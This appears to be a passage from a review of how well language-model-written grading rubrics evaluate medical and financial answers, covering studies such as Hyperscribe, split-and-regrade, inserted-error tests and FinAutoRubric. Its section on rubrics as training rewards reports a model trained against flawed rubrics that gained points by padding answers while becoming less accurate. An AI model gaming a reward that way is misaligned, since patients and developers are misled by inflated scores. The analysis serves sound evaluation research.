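The best evidence that a model can replace a clinician in writing rubrics comes from Shah and colleagues, who evaluated Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical consultations into updates to the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which sells the record system, developed Hyperscribe. The 823 cases were 736 real consultations and 87 synthetic ones. In the final benchmark, each case had two rubrics, written by different clinicians from a group of 20.

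Before writing a rubric, each clinician compared three to five AI-drafted notes and chose the best and the worst. A model then used the new rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the preferred note's lowest score was higher than the rejected note's highest score. For example, a rubric would fail if the preferred note scored 78%, 82% and 85% and the rejected note scored 60%, 65% and 79%, because 78 is less than 79. This is a strict test of whether a rubric captures its author's preference, and only 53% of the clinicians' rubrics passed. But a rubric with a false criterion can still pass, as it can with the OpenRubrics filter.

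OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote one rubric for each case. The researchers did not apply the acceptance rule to these rubrics, which put o3 at a disadvantage. They used all three rubrics for each case to score ten notes from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. The table gives the medians.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
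|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly better than o3's agreed with either. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, or slightly better. Ignoring ties, a tau between 0.42 and 0.46 means that the rubrics put 71% to 73% of pairs of notes in the same order. The range for two clinicians, 0.38 to 0.43, means 69% to about 72%.

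Shah and colleagues warn that some of this convergence happened because the notes improved. By the fifth version, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When most notes are nearly perfect, they differ so little that even two good rubrics will often rank them differently. On average across the table's figures, agreement between clinicians fell from 0.53 in the first four versions to 0.41 in the last three, while agreement between clinicians and o3 rose from 0.38 to 0.44. About two thirds of o3's gain relative to the clinicians therefore came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

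The researchers attribute the rest to the model's rubrics getting better. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the costs, in which o3 produced 823 rubrics in total, one for each case. If the same rubrics scored all seven versions, only the notes can have improved. The newer notes may have differed from one another in ways that o3's criteria detected better.

The design also created some agreement, because every rubric, whoever wrote it, had to include one criterion about completeness and another about not repeating information already in the chart. The median rubric had five criteria, so these two could account for a good part of the ranking.

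More importantly, the rubrics tested whether a note faithfully recorded the consultation. If a patient said she had stopped taking a blood pressure drug, a criterion could require the note to include this, but the rubric did not assess whether stopping was wise. The model could find the facts for its criteria in the transcript and the patient's record. The study provides little evidence about the harder task of writing a rubric from the question alone, and its authors say the agreement concerns ranking rather than clinical equivalence.

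Canvas Medical also had an interest in the result. Four of the nine authors were employees or contractors who had developed Hyperscribe, and the company paid for the clinicians' work. The other five authors were among the clinicians who evaluated Hyperscribe. The study covered one product within one record system, and independent researchers have not yet shown that the result holds elsewhere.

The difference in cost is less open to dispute. Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which comes to about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The 823 model rubrics cost about $14 in total, or 2 cents each, before any expert checking. If a clinician spent two minutes reviewing each rubric, the review would add $3.33, and the saving would shrink from a factor of more than 1,000 to about nine.

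These results are compatible with the large gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The models in that study had to decide what mattered from the question alone, and then choose between answers selected to mislead. Shah and colleagues gave o3 the source material and tested it on a product's ordinary output. Their result is somewhat encouraging for a hospital that wants to compare drafts of consultation notes, but the hospital cannot assume that it applies to testing medical advice.

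### Direct counts of faulty criteria

None of these comparisons measures the share of criteria that are false. Experts would have to check generated criteria one by one and record their verdicts, and few such counts have been published. In medicine, *JHealthBench-L* comes closest to such a count. Its researchers gave GPT-5.5 access to web search and had it adapt physicians' criteria from HealthBench to Japanese practice and cite its sources. For example, the model replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japanese ones and US blood pressure categories with those in the Japanese guidelines.

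Five specialists then reviewed 1,030 criteria in 79 consultations. They accepted the model's draft for 831 criteria (80.7%), returned to a plain machine translation for 149 (14.5%), wrote their own version for 45 (4.4%) and deleted the remaining five. A rejected draft was not necessarily wrong, because a specialist might prefer the translation when the original needed no adaptation.

Two other physicians reviewed the criteria without knowing who or what had written each one. At least one of them flagged 5.0% of the accepted model drafts (about 41), 14.1% of the plain translations and 6.7% of the specialists' own versions, though the last figure is only three criteria out of 45. Most flags in all three groups concerned medical accuracy, unclear wording, weights or structure, such as duplicated or compound requirements. The share of accepted drafts that the reviewers thought medically false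 is therefore at most 5%, and probably lower.

That figure describes drafts that had already passed one specialist. The error rate before any expert saw them is less certain, ranging from 4% (about 41 of 1,030) if every rejected draft was sound to 23% (about 240) if every rejected draft was faulty. Both figures assume that the reviewers flagged only real errors and missed none.

The task was also easier than writing a rubric from scratch. Physicians had already decided what each criterion should test and how many points it was worth, and the model kept those weights. It mainly had to change details and had sources to consult. A model that has to choose the criteria, recall the facts and set the weights has more opportunities to make mistakes, so its error rate could be considerably higher than in this study.

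Experts have reviewed model-written criteria on a much larger scale. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients, covering the questions that a doctor should ask in a consultation. One model proposed criteria based on medical evidence, another scored them and rejected the weaker ones, and clinical experts then filtered the rest. The 60,000 are the criteria that the experts kept. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many they removed and why, since an expert might remove a true criterion because it was unimportant. That rate would still apply only to criteria that a model had already screened.

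The comparisons available for law and finance also don't show how often generated rubrics state something false. In finance, Lee and colleagues found that a generated rubric can include the right criterion without the right value. Comparing rubrics by topic would count such a criterion as a match. *Rubricon* scores the same answers to *PRBench*'s law and finance tasks with generated and expert rubrics, and measures how closely the resulting rankings agree. Even perfect agreement would not rule out false criteria, since a false criterion that every answer fails leaves the ranking unchanged.

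## What does a faulty rubric do to the scores?

A single false criterion can reverse the ranking of two answers. The paracetamol rubric awards 5 points for the maximum daily dose, 3 for the warning about liver disease and 2 for explaining when to seek help. Suppose one answer gets all three right, while another differs only in saying that an adult can take 6 g a day, which can damage the liver. With the correct dose in the rubric, the first answer scores 10 and the second scores 5. If the writer model also puts 6 g in the criterion, the first scores 5 and the second scores 10.

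| Answer | Score with the correct rubric | Score with the faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Says 4 g | 10 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| Says 6 g | 5 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The fault takes 5 points from the correct answer and gives 5 to the dangerous one, so the gap between them shifts by 10 points, twice the criterion's weight. The other criteria in this rubric total 5 points, so a correct answer can at best tie with a 6 g answer, and only if it earns all 5 and the 6 g answer earns none.

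### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Developers usually average scores over hundreds of questions, which reduces the damage. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and 40 of the rubrics have a fault like the 6 g limit. If two AI systems answer every question correctly, each loses half the points on those 40 questions. Both averages fall by 5 percentage points, so the ranking doesn't change. But on a longer test, the averages would still be 5 points too low if a tenth of the rubrics had the same kind of fault.

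Faulty rubrics can change the ranking when the systems make different mistakes. Suppose that on each of the 40 questions with faulty rubrics, out of 400, one system gives the correct answer and the other gives the false answer in the rubric. Each fault then shifts the gap between the two systems on that question by 100 percentage points. If chance decides which system is wrong each time, most of the shifts cancel out. The average gap is typically distorted (by one standard deviation) by 100 × √40 ÷ 400, or about 1.6 points. In a test with 1,600 questions and 160 faulty rubrics, this falls to 0.8 points.

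If one system always makes the same mistakes as the rubrics, the scoring errors don't cancel out. The distortion is 100 × 40 ÷ 400, or 10 points, and it is still 10 points with 1,600 questions. This could happen if the system is related to the writer model, such as a later version or a model trained on its answers. If both learned the mistaken 6 g limit, the writer model puts it in the rubric and the related system earns points for repeating it. An unrelated system that gives the right dose then looks worse than it is.

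The size of this effect depends on how often related models share factual errors. The closest evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models as graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The weaker model wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both passed answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement. This suggests that a second model may not catch the first one's errors. It doesn't show that related models share more errors than unrelated ones, because both graders came from the same company and models can make the same kind of mistake without sharing a factual error.

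### Criteria that bundle several requirements

Dixit and Hosseini used a method they call "split-and-regrade" to measure how scores change when criteria that bundle several requirements are split up. The RIFT taxonomy classes such criteria as non-atomic. In existing rubrics, Dixit and Hosseini replaced each criterion that bundled N requirements for P points with N separate criteria worth P ÷ N points each. They left the rest of the rubric unchanged and had the same grader score the same answers again.

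The direction of the change depends on the wording, as these examples of criteria with three parts show.

| Bundled criterion | What the answer contains | Points before the split | Points after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 for mentioning at least one of three warning signs | One warning sign | 6 | 2 |
| +6 for mentioning all of three warning signs | Two warning signs | 0 | 4 |
| −6 for making at least one of three dangerous suggestions | One dangerous suggestion | −6 | −2 |

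Splitting an "at least one of" criterion lowers the score of an answer that contains only one part, because the original criterion gave that answer full marks. Splitting an "all of" criterion raises the score of an incomplete answer, which originally got nothing. If the grader had become more lenient the second time, scores would have risen for both kinds of criterion, so the opposite predictions help distinguish the effect of splitting from a change in leniency.

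The main test used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and rubrics written by physicians. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, splitting it lowered the average score by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, both wrote and graded the answers. When GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, the drop was 15.9 points. In conversations with "all of" criteria, splitting them raised scores by 18.9 points. The paper's abstract gives 15.9 points as the largest shift, although its results include the 18.9-point rise. Across the whole benchmark, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 2.7 points. These effects were smaller because many conversations had no bundled criteria.

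Dixit and Hosseini then checked whether the splits changed how the models ranked. Six models answered the same 512 conversations, and two of the six graded all the answers, including their own. Splitting every bundled criterion lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and 0.6 to 2.2 under the other, but the order of the six models stayed the same under both (Kendall's tau = 1). When the researchers added a seventh model, which had answered fewer of the conversations, two models that had been only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader.

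The ranking stayed the same because the splits affected all the models by similar amounts. A hospital choosing between the six models would probably make the same choice with either version of the rubric, but one that required a minimum score might make a different decision depending on the version. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 53.3% with the original rubrics and 51.2% with the split ones, so it would pass a 52% threshold only with the originals.

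This stability may not extend to false criteria. Bundling affects any incomplete answer, whichever model wrote it, but a criterion that requires a false dose rewards only models that give that dose. Dixit and Hosseini measured how bundling changes scores but did not test the other faults.

Splitting the "at least one of" criteria had the opposite overall effect in MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations about mental health and criteria written by experts. The effect reversed because 53% of the "at least one of" criteria there are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional, and splitting a penalty reduces the deduction for an answer that makes only one of the listed mistakes. Scores rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points for all four models tested under one grader, and for three of the four under the other. The rankings again stayed the same.

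In LiveMedBench, a collection of online medical cases with model-generated rubrics, scores changed in the predicted directions but by less than one point. Part of the reason is that answers contained exactly one of the listed items for only about 10% of the "at least one of" criteria, compared with 24% in HealthBench Professional. The program that split the LiveMedBench criteria was also less reliable. Two models checked a sample of its splits, and one accepted 73% but the other only 27%.

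A change in score does not prove that the original criterion was wrong. A physician who asks for "at least one of" three equally suitable drugs doesn't want the answer to recommend all three, and splitting that criterion would take points from a sensible answer that recommends only one. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge this and leave clinicians to decide which version is better. Their experiment shows how much a drafting choice can change a score even when every fact in the rubric is true.

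### Estimates of how common the faults are

Dixit and Hosseini also had five models look for faults in HealthBench Professional, using the earlier version of RIFT. The table compares how often GPT-5.4, their main judge, found each fault with how often at least three of the five models found it.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
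| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

The individual models disagreed even more widely. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 41.9% of the items were hackable, and between 12.4% and 89.7% of conversations had a rubric that barely distinguished good answers from bad. The models also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the failure mode. They agreed much more when they applied the criteria to grade answers, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

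No clinicians labelled the faults, so the majority figure shows only what most of the models agreed on. The finding that 89% of physicians' rubrics omit something important may be too high, because a model can nearly always suggest something else that an answer could mention, and a physician may have left it out on purpose. If the figure is right, the benchmark has a serious problem. The models also missed faults that are easy to find. In MentalHealthBench, two of them labelled only about 6% of the criteria containing "at least one of" or "all of" as non-atomic, although a text search would find every one.

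### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can also give a misleading score because it omits a criterion. Suppose an answer states the 4 g daily limit correctly but tells the reader to take 2 g at a time, when the usual maximum for a single dose is 1 g. The paracetamol rubric has no criterion for single doses, so the answer still scores 10 out of 10.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by inserting errors into medical answers. They listed 13 error types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, and two other models decided which error types could apply to each answer. Another model then inserted a single error and changed as little else as possible. The altered answers had to pass an automated check on the size of the edit, and a model had to confirm that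 the error was present and could affect a patient's care. A grader then scored the original and altered answers separately with the benchmark's own rubric.

The researchers summarised the results as a paired AUROC. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a common measure of how well a test separates two groups.) Each pair counts as 1 if the original answer scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if the altered answer scores higher. The paired AUROC is the average:

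paired AUROC = (pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If the original wins three of ten pairs, ties six and loses one, the result is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.6, because each tie counts as half a win. A rubric that always gave the original a higher score would get 1. A rubric that always scored both members of a pair equally would get 0.5, the same as picking at random.

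| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubrics | Original higher | Tied | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | A language model | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Most of the inserted errors made no difference to the score. When the scores did differ, the original answer scored higher in about 74% of pairs on HealthBench and 65% on HealthBench Professional. The low AUROC values therefore come mainly from ties. HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, so its rubrics are less likely to cover the altered fact.

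Rubrics written by physicians also had this problem. LiveMedBench's model-generated rubrics did slightly better than HealthBench Professional's physician-written ones, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways for this to show whether models or physicians write better rubrics.

How often the original answer outscored the one with an error depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original usually scored higher for only three types: telling someone who needed medical attention to wait (a paired AUROC of 0.846), recommending the wrong treatment (0.774) and missing a contraindication (0.761). A physician can foresee these mistakes when writing a rubric. The AUROC was only 0.541 for dosage errors and 0.518 for threshold errors, such as a wrong blood pressure target. Neither result was clearly better than chance, and the same was true on the other two benchmarks. Yet clinicians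 who reviewed a sample agreed that every dosage and threshold error in it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They disagreed about some of the other types.

Farrow and colleagues did not check whether o3's original answers were correct, so some inserted errors may have replaced statements that were already wrong. A tie would be reasonable in those cases. The errors were also artificial, and models' own errors could be easier or harder to detect. The main result was similar whichever of three models inserted the errors, with values between 0.599 and 0.611 on HealthBench. Ties remained the most common outcome when two other models graded the answers.

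### Specific and generic criteria

Farrow and colleagues also studied how the wording of criteria affects the detection of errors, using a dataset called MedHallu. Each question has a correct answer taken from a research abstract and a plausible false answer written by a language model. The researchers scored 490 such pairs with three kinds of rubric:

- They wrote a generic rubric themselves, with 12 criteria such as "The response must be medically accurate".
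- The OpenRubrics method generated about 8 criteria per question. They took the question into account but stated general principles.
- A method called RubricHub generated about 29 criteria per question, most of which stated particular medical facts.

The table gives the paired AUROC for each rubric with three graders, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
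|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by the researchers | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics, generated | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub, generated | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

The specific rubrics did best with every grader and helped the weakest grader most. With the generic rubric, the grader had to supply the medical facts itself. Qwen3-14B often couldn't, and on the hardest pairs it scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one. The RubricHub criteria contained the facts, so Qwen3-14B did almost as well with them as GPT-4.1 did with the generic rubric. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the RubricHub rubrics, GPT-4.1's result on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

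But tailoring a rubric to the question did not always help. GPT-4.1 did worse with the OpenRubrics criteria than with the generic rubric, which had it judge the answer's accuracy directly. A generated rubric that contains no facts can make a capable grader less likely to check the answer's facts.

The researchers also gave RubricHub the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, an unusual advantage that let it take facts from the right source. A simple program that checked whether each answer agreed with the same abstract did nearly as well on the hardest pairs. If a model writes a rubric without such a source and gets a fact wrong, the specific wording that helps a weak grader will lead that grader to reward the false answer.

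### Checking the answer as well as the rubric

Adding criteria that name specific errors can catch more of them. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types to some HealthBench rubrics. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors. However, the researchers already knew which types of error they had inserted, which nobody knows in a real test. The criteria also led the grader to label real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

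The researchers also checked answers against outside sources, using 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original and altered answers had the same rubric score. A program split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence and checked whether the evidence supported each claim. It selected the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that had not changed the rubric score.

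But the program also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the claims may have been real errors, while others may have been true statements for which the search found no good source. Until someone checks these claims, a hospital can't tell how many of the program's warnings would be false alarms. The result is good evidence that rubrics miss errors a search can find, but weaker evidence that the search can replace a clinician's review.

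### Rubrics as training rewards

A faulty rubric distorts test scores, and it can also change the model if it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores them against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored high.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the paracetamol question, all with the liver warning and the advice to seek help. Fourteen say 4 g and two say 6 g. If the rubric wrongly requires 6 g, the fourteen correct answers score 5, the two dangerous ones score 10, and the average is about 5.6. A common training method, which Mahmoud and colleagues used, compares each answer's score with the average for its group, so it would make the 6 g answer more likely and the 4 g answer less likely. The average score would rise as the model got worse, and a developer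 who watched only that score would think the training was working.

The false criterion has no such effect if all 16 answers say 4 g, because they all score 5 and training favors none of them. The model can learn the error only if it already makes it sometimes. Errors that the model shares with the writer model are therefore a particular concern, because the model is likely to make them often.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when training rubrics omit important penalties, though they did not test false criteria like this one. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions with RubricHub's generated rubrics, using GPT-OSS-120B to grade the answers. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then compared the trained and original models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without them.

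In 432 of the 500 comparisons, the panel of three models reached a majority preference both with and without the rubrics. It preferred the trained model's answer in 373 of these (86%) when it had the rubrics, but the original model's answer in 355 (82%) when it didn't. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 85.8% and 78.4%.

Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the disagreement.

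| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, and nearly tripled their length. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain points by adding material and lose few or none if some of it was false. Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was not clearly higher in answers that met more criteria. This suggests the model made more errors mainly because it said more.

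The same thing happened to a lesser extent on HealthBench, which has more penalties. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31%, while the panel's rating of its factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36. Physicians wrote the rubrics used for that score, so this result is harder to dismiss as a flaw in generated rubrics.

The study doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not test whether adding penalties would prevent the problem. All the judges were also models, and when they compared answers without the rubric, they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and give low marks for padding, which put long answers at a disadvantage. The fall in accuracy is still a serious warning for medicine, since it appeared in all three models' independent judgments.

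A better grader reduced the damage but did not remove it. The medical model's overall rating fell by about 2.3 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, and by about one point when GPT-OSS-120B did. GPT-4o-mini gave more unearned credit as training went on. All three stronger models rejected 39% of the credit it had newly awarded near the start of training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. These were grading mistakes, but even a perfect grader could not deduct points for a false claim that no criterion covers.

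Some developers now give the grader evidence as well as criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that research and write reports, pairs each factual criterion with the source material that supports it. An auditor would find a wrong dose more easily with the source next to the criterion. The source would not help with a false claim on a subject that the rubric leaves out.

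## Which errors can automated checks remove before an expert looks?

Storing a source next to a criterion helps both human auditors and programs. A program can open the source, find the figure and redo the calculation, so it can catch a miscopied number before an expert reads the rubric.

An expert rubric from BigFinanceBench, a set of finance research questions, contains an error that such a check can find. The question asks for two debt ratios for QVC Group, which owns the QVC shopping channel. One criterion gives a year's operating profit, by the company's own measure, as $888 million. Two others divide by $880 million instead, which gives ratios of 7.52 and 5.45. But the criteria for the final answers require 7.45 and 5.40, the ratios that follow from $888 million, so no answer can meet all the criteria. Lee and colleagues counted three faulty expert rubrics for a set of 45 questions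 that includes this one. They did not count this rubric, so the true number is at least four.

### How FinAutoRubric checks a rubric

The expert guidance behind Lee and colleagues' FinAutoRubric includes ten principles, one of which requires every comparison to use the correct company, period and accounting basis. The models receive the guidance as instructions, and a controlling program enforces parts of it as fixed rules.

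Models then use the principles to build a "Task Bank" of reusable criteria. They strip the companies and dates from analysts' questions, group those that need the same kind of analysis, and write criteria for each group. Experts screen the results and remove duplicate or unnecessary tasks. The bank contains 200 tasks with about six criteria each, and none of the criteria includes a figure.

For each new question, a model separates the task from details such as the company and period, and looks for a match in the bank. If nothing fits, it writes new criteria from the principles. It also records any important phrase with more than one reasonable meaning. The program sets the cutoff date for sources and divides 100 points equally among the things the question asks for. This happens before the research starts, so the findings can't influence the initial weights.

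The writer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, must take every expected value from a cited source or calculate it with a script. It never has access to a reference answer or the answers that the rubric will score. A reviewer model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reopens every source, checks its date against the cutoff and rederives every value. It can't edit the draft, so it sends objections back to the writer model.

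A separate Claude session then reviews the rubric as a whole and can split criteria, merge them or move points. The program accepts these changes only if the points still add up to 100, more than half of them go to the results the user requested, and a fresh session confirms the edit. If a rubric fails, the program stops and calls in a person, who can restart the process from the failed stage but can't waive the rules.

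One BigFinanceBench question asks what share of its capital spending Texas Roadhouse, a US restaurant company, devoted to its Bubba's 33 chain, as a simple average over five quarters. The company's filings give no separate figures for the fourth quarter of 2024, so the writer subtracted the first 39 weeks from the full year:

- Bubba's 33: $38.557 million − $25.268 million = $13.289 million
- Whole company: $354.341 million − $246.539 million = $107.802 million

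The share for that quarter is 12.3%, and the average of the five quarterly shares is 11.8%. Dividing the five-quarter totals would give 11.4%, but the writer rejected that method because the question asks for a simple average. The reviewer opened all five filings and got the same result.

The writer's draft gave all 100 points for the final figure. The second review reduced this to 60 and gave 20 points for using the right quarters and method and 20 for deriving the missing quarter, so an answer with one arithmetic error could earn some credit.

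### FinAutoRubric's results

Lee and colleagues compared FinAutoRubric with five simpler generators on 125 questions from three benchmarks with expert rubrics. They measured coverage, the share of the expert's criteria that also appeared in the generated rubric. The stricter measure counted a match only if both criteria had the same expected value, and the looser one ignored values. The table compares FinAutoRubric with direct generation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubric in one step without research.

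| Benchmark | FinAutoRubric, same value | Direct generation, same value | FinAutoRubric, ignoring values | Direct generation, ignoring values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% | 77.7% | 65.1% |
| FrontierFinance (Zhang and colleagues' version) | 40.7% | 32.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 46.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |

The simpler generators often included the right criteria but did not supply the answers. On Finance Agent Benchmark, the generator EvalAgent covered 95.3% of the experts' criteria when values were ignored, but only 19.3% when the values had to match. EvalAgent had web access, so being able to search was not enough. FinAutoRubric did better because its rules required the writer to find a value for each criterion.

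A good generated rubric can have low coverage when the expert's criteria go beyond the question. One FrontierFinance question asks for Tesla's revenue breakdown in the latest quarter, but seven of the expert's 16 criteria concern the full year. A generated rubric that covers only what the question asks loses coverage by omitting them.

On BigFinanceBench, FinAutoRubric's scores also matched the experts' ranking of answers more closely than those of the next best generator, TICK (a tau-b of 0.616 compared with 0.522), although the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero. FinAutoRubric led TICK on Finance Agent Benchmark (0.678 to 0.620) and trailed EvalAgent on FrontierFinance (0.510 to 0.536), but both differences were within the margin of error. FinAutoRubric's scores still differed from the experts' by 19 to 22 percentage points on average, so a bank that set a pass mark using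 expert rubrics could not safely keep it after switching to generated ones.

The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the BigFinanceBench test.

| Version | Tau-b | Average score gap | Coverage, same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.616 | 19.0 points | 60.8% |
| Without the Task Bank | 0.581 | 18.4 points | 56.0% |
| Without separating the task from its details | 0.485 | 24.3 points | 57.9% |
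| Without the reviews | 0.523 | 28.5 points | 41.9% |

Removing the reviews reduced coverage by 19 percentage points, but the test doesn't separate the effect of correcting errors from that of adding criteria. In the Bubba's 33 example, the reviewer found nothing wrong, and the rubric changed only because the second review added criteria for intermediate steps. BigFinanceBench's experts often score such steps, so adding them can raise coverage without correcting any errors.

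The third row is also hard to interpret. That version lacked some of the other checks too, and it produced no acceptable rubric for 11 of the 50 questions, which counted as zero coverage. Its average coverage on the other 39 was about 74%, but those questions may have been easier.

Three analysts then compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without being told which was which. They preferred the FinAutoRubric version in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert version in 21, with 7 ties. The analysts were in-house, and half of the paper's authors work at LinqAlpha, the company behind the system, so an independent panel should repeat the comparison. The expert and generated rubrics also used different point scales, which could have helped the analysts guess the source.

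The analysts still found faults that had passed every automated check. One rubric gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about how the share price reacted. Another allowed a 1% error in a calculation that depended on the number of days in the company's financial year. A 52-week year has 364 days, so an answer that wrongly used 365 would be off by only 0.3% and would pass.

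These checks take much longer than a single request to a model. The writer has up to an hour for each question, and the reviewers have another 50 minutes. That much time may be reasonable for a benchmark of 100 questions, but it would be expensive for a training set of 20,000.

### An automated audit in medicine

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, describe a quicker process for medical questions. A model searches sources such as the British National Formulary and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and condenses the results into a list of individual facts. Separately, it lists what a good reply should ask the patient and what tone it should take. It drafts a rubric from both lists, then audits the draft in three steps:

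1. It adds a criterion for any important fact that the draft omits.
2. It deletes criteria that the lists do not support or that are irrelevant to the question.
3. It merges criteria that test the same thing, but keeps distinct safety warnings separate.

The whole process takes about 43 seconds per question. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B does all the work, including the audit of its own draft.

The researchers tested the rubrics on 254 HealthBench conversations and LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. They split the experts' criteria into single requirements and used GPT-4.1 to count how many of these each generated rubric covered.

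| Rubric | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Same general rubric for every question | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, in one step | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o, in one step | 40.8% | 28.8% |
| Search and audit | 50.2% | 31.9% |

The percentages depend heavily on which model judges coverage. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, the general rubric's coverage of HealthBench rose from 4.2% to 28.5%. The search-and-audit method still had the highest coverage, at 41.2% compared with 34.1% for GPT-4o.

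Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics helped a grader detect a single harmful change, such as the removal of a warning about who should not take a drug. GPT-4.1 scored the original HealthBench answer above the altered one in 38.2% of pairs with the audited rubrics, 30.4% with GPT-4o's and 18.5% with no rubric. With the audited rubrics, the other 61.8% of pairs tied, so most changes still made no difference to the verdict. The average gap between the original and altered answers' scores was 4.97 points with GPT-4o's rubrics and 8.66 with the audited ones, but these are raw points, so a rubric with larger weights can widen the gap without detecting more errors.

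In a further test, a small model revised its answers using feedback based on the rubrics. Its scores on the physicians' criteria rose by 9.2 percentage points using the audited rubrics, 6.7 points using GPT-4o's rubrics, and 15.2 points using the physicians' own.

The audit accounts for only part of the improvement. Removing it lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points on HealthBench and 11.7 on LLMEval-Med, while removing the list of questions and tone lowered it by 14.6 and 23.9 points. Much of the method's advantage therefore came from working out what the patient needed rather than from removing false criteria.

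The audit can also leave faults in place or create new ones. Its merging step produces criteria that bundle several requirements, and Dixit and Hosseini found that bundling can change scores considerably. The paper's example of a finished rubric grades answers to a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asks how many more years they can expect to live. An answer gains 5 points for acknowledging the significance of cardiovascular disease and loses 3 for failing to, so this one omission makes an 8-point difference. Another criterion penalises "inaccurate or misleading information" without defining what would be inaccurate.

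A more serious weakness is that the auditing step checks the draft against the model's list of facts without reopening the sources. Suppose the model misreads a page and lists the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 6 g. The audit would then accept a criterion that uses 6 g and delete one that correctly uses 4 g as unsupported. FinAutoRubric's reviewer might catch this error because it goes back to the original page.

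### Filters based on good and bad answers

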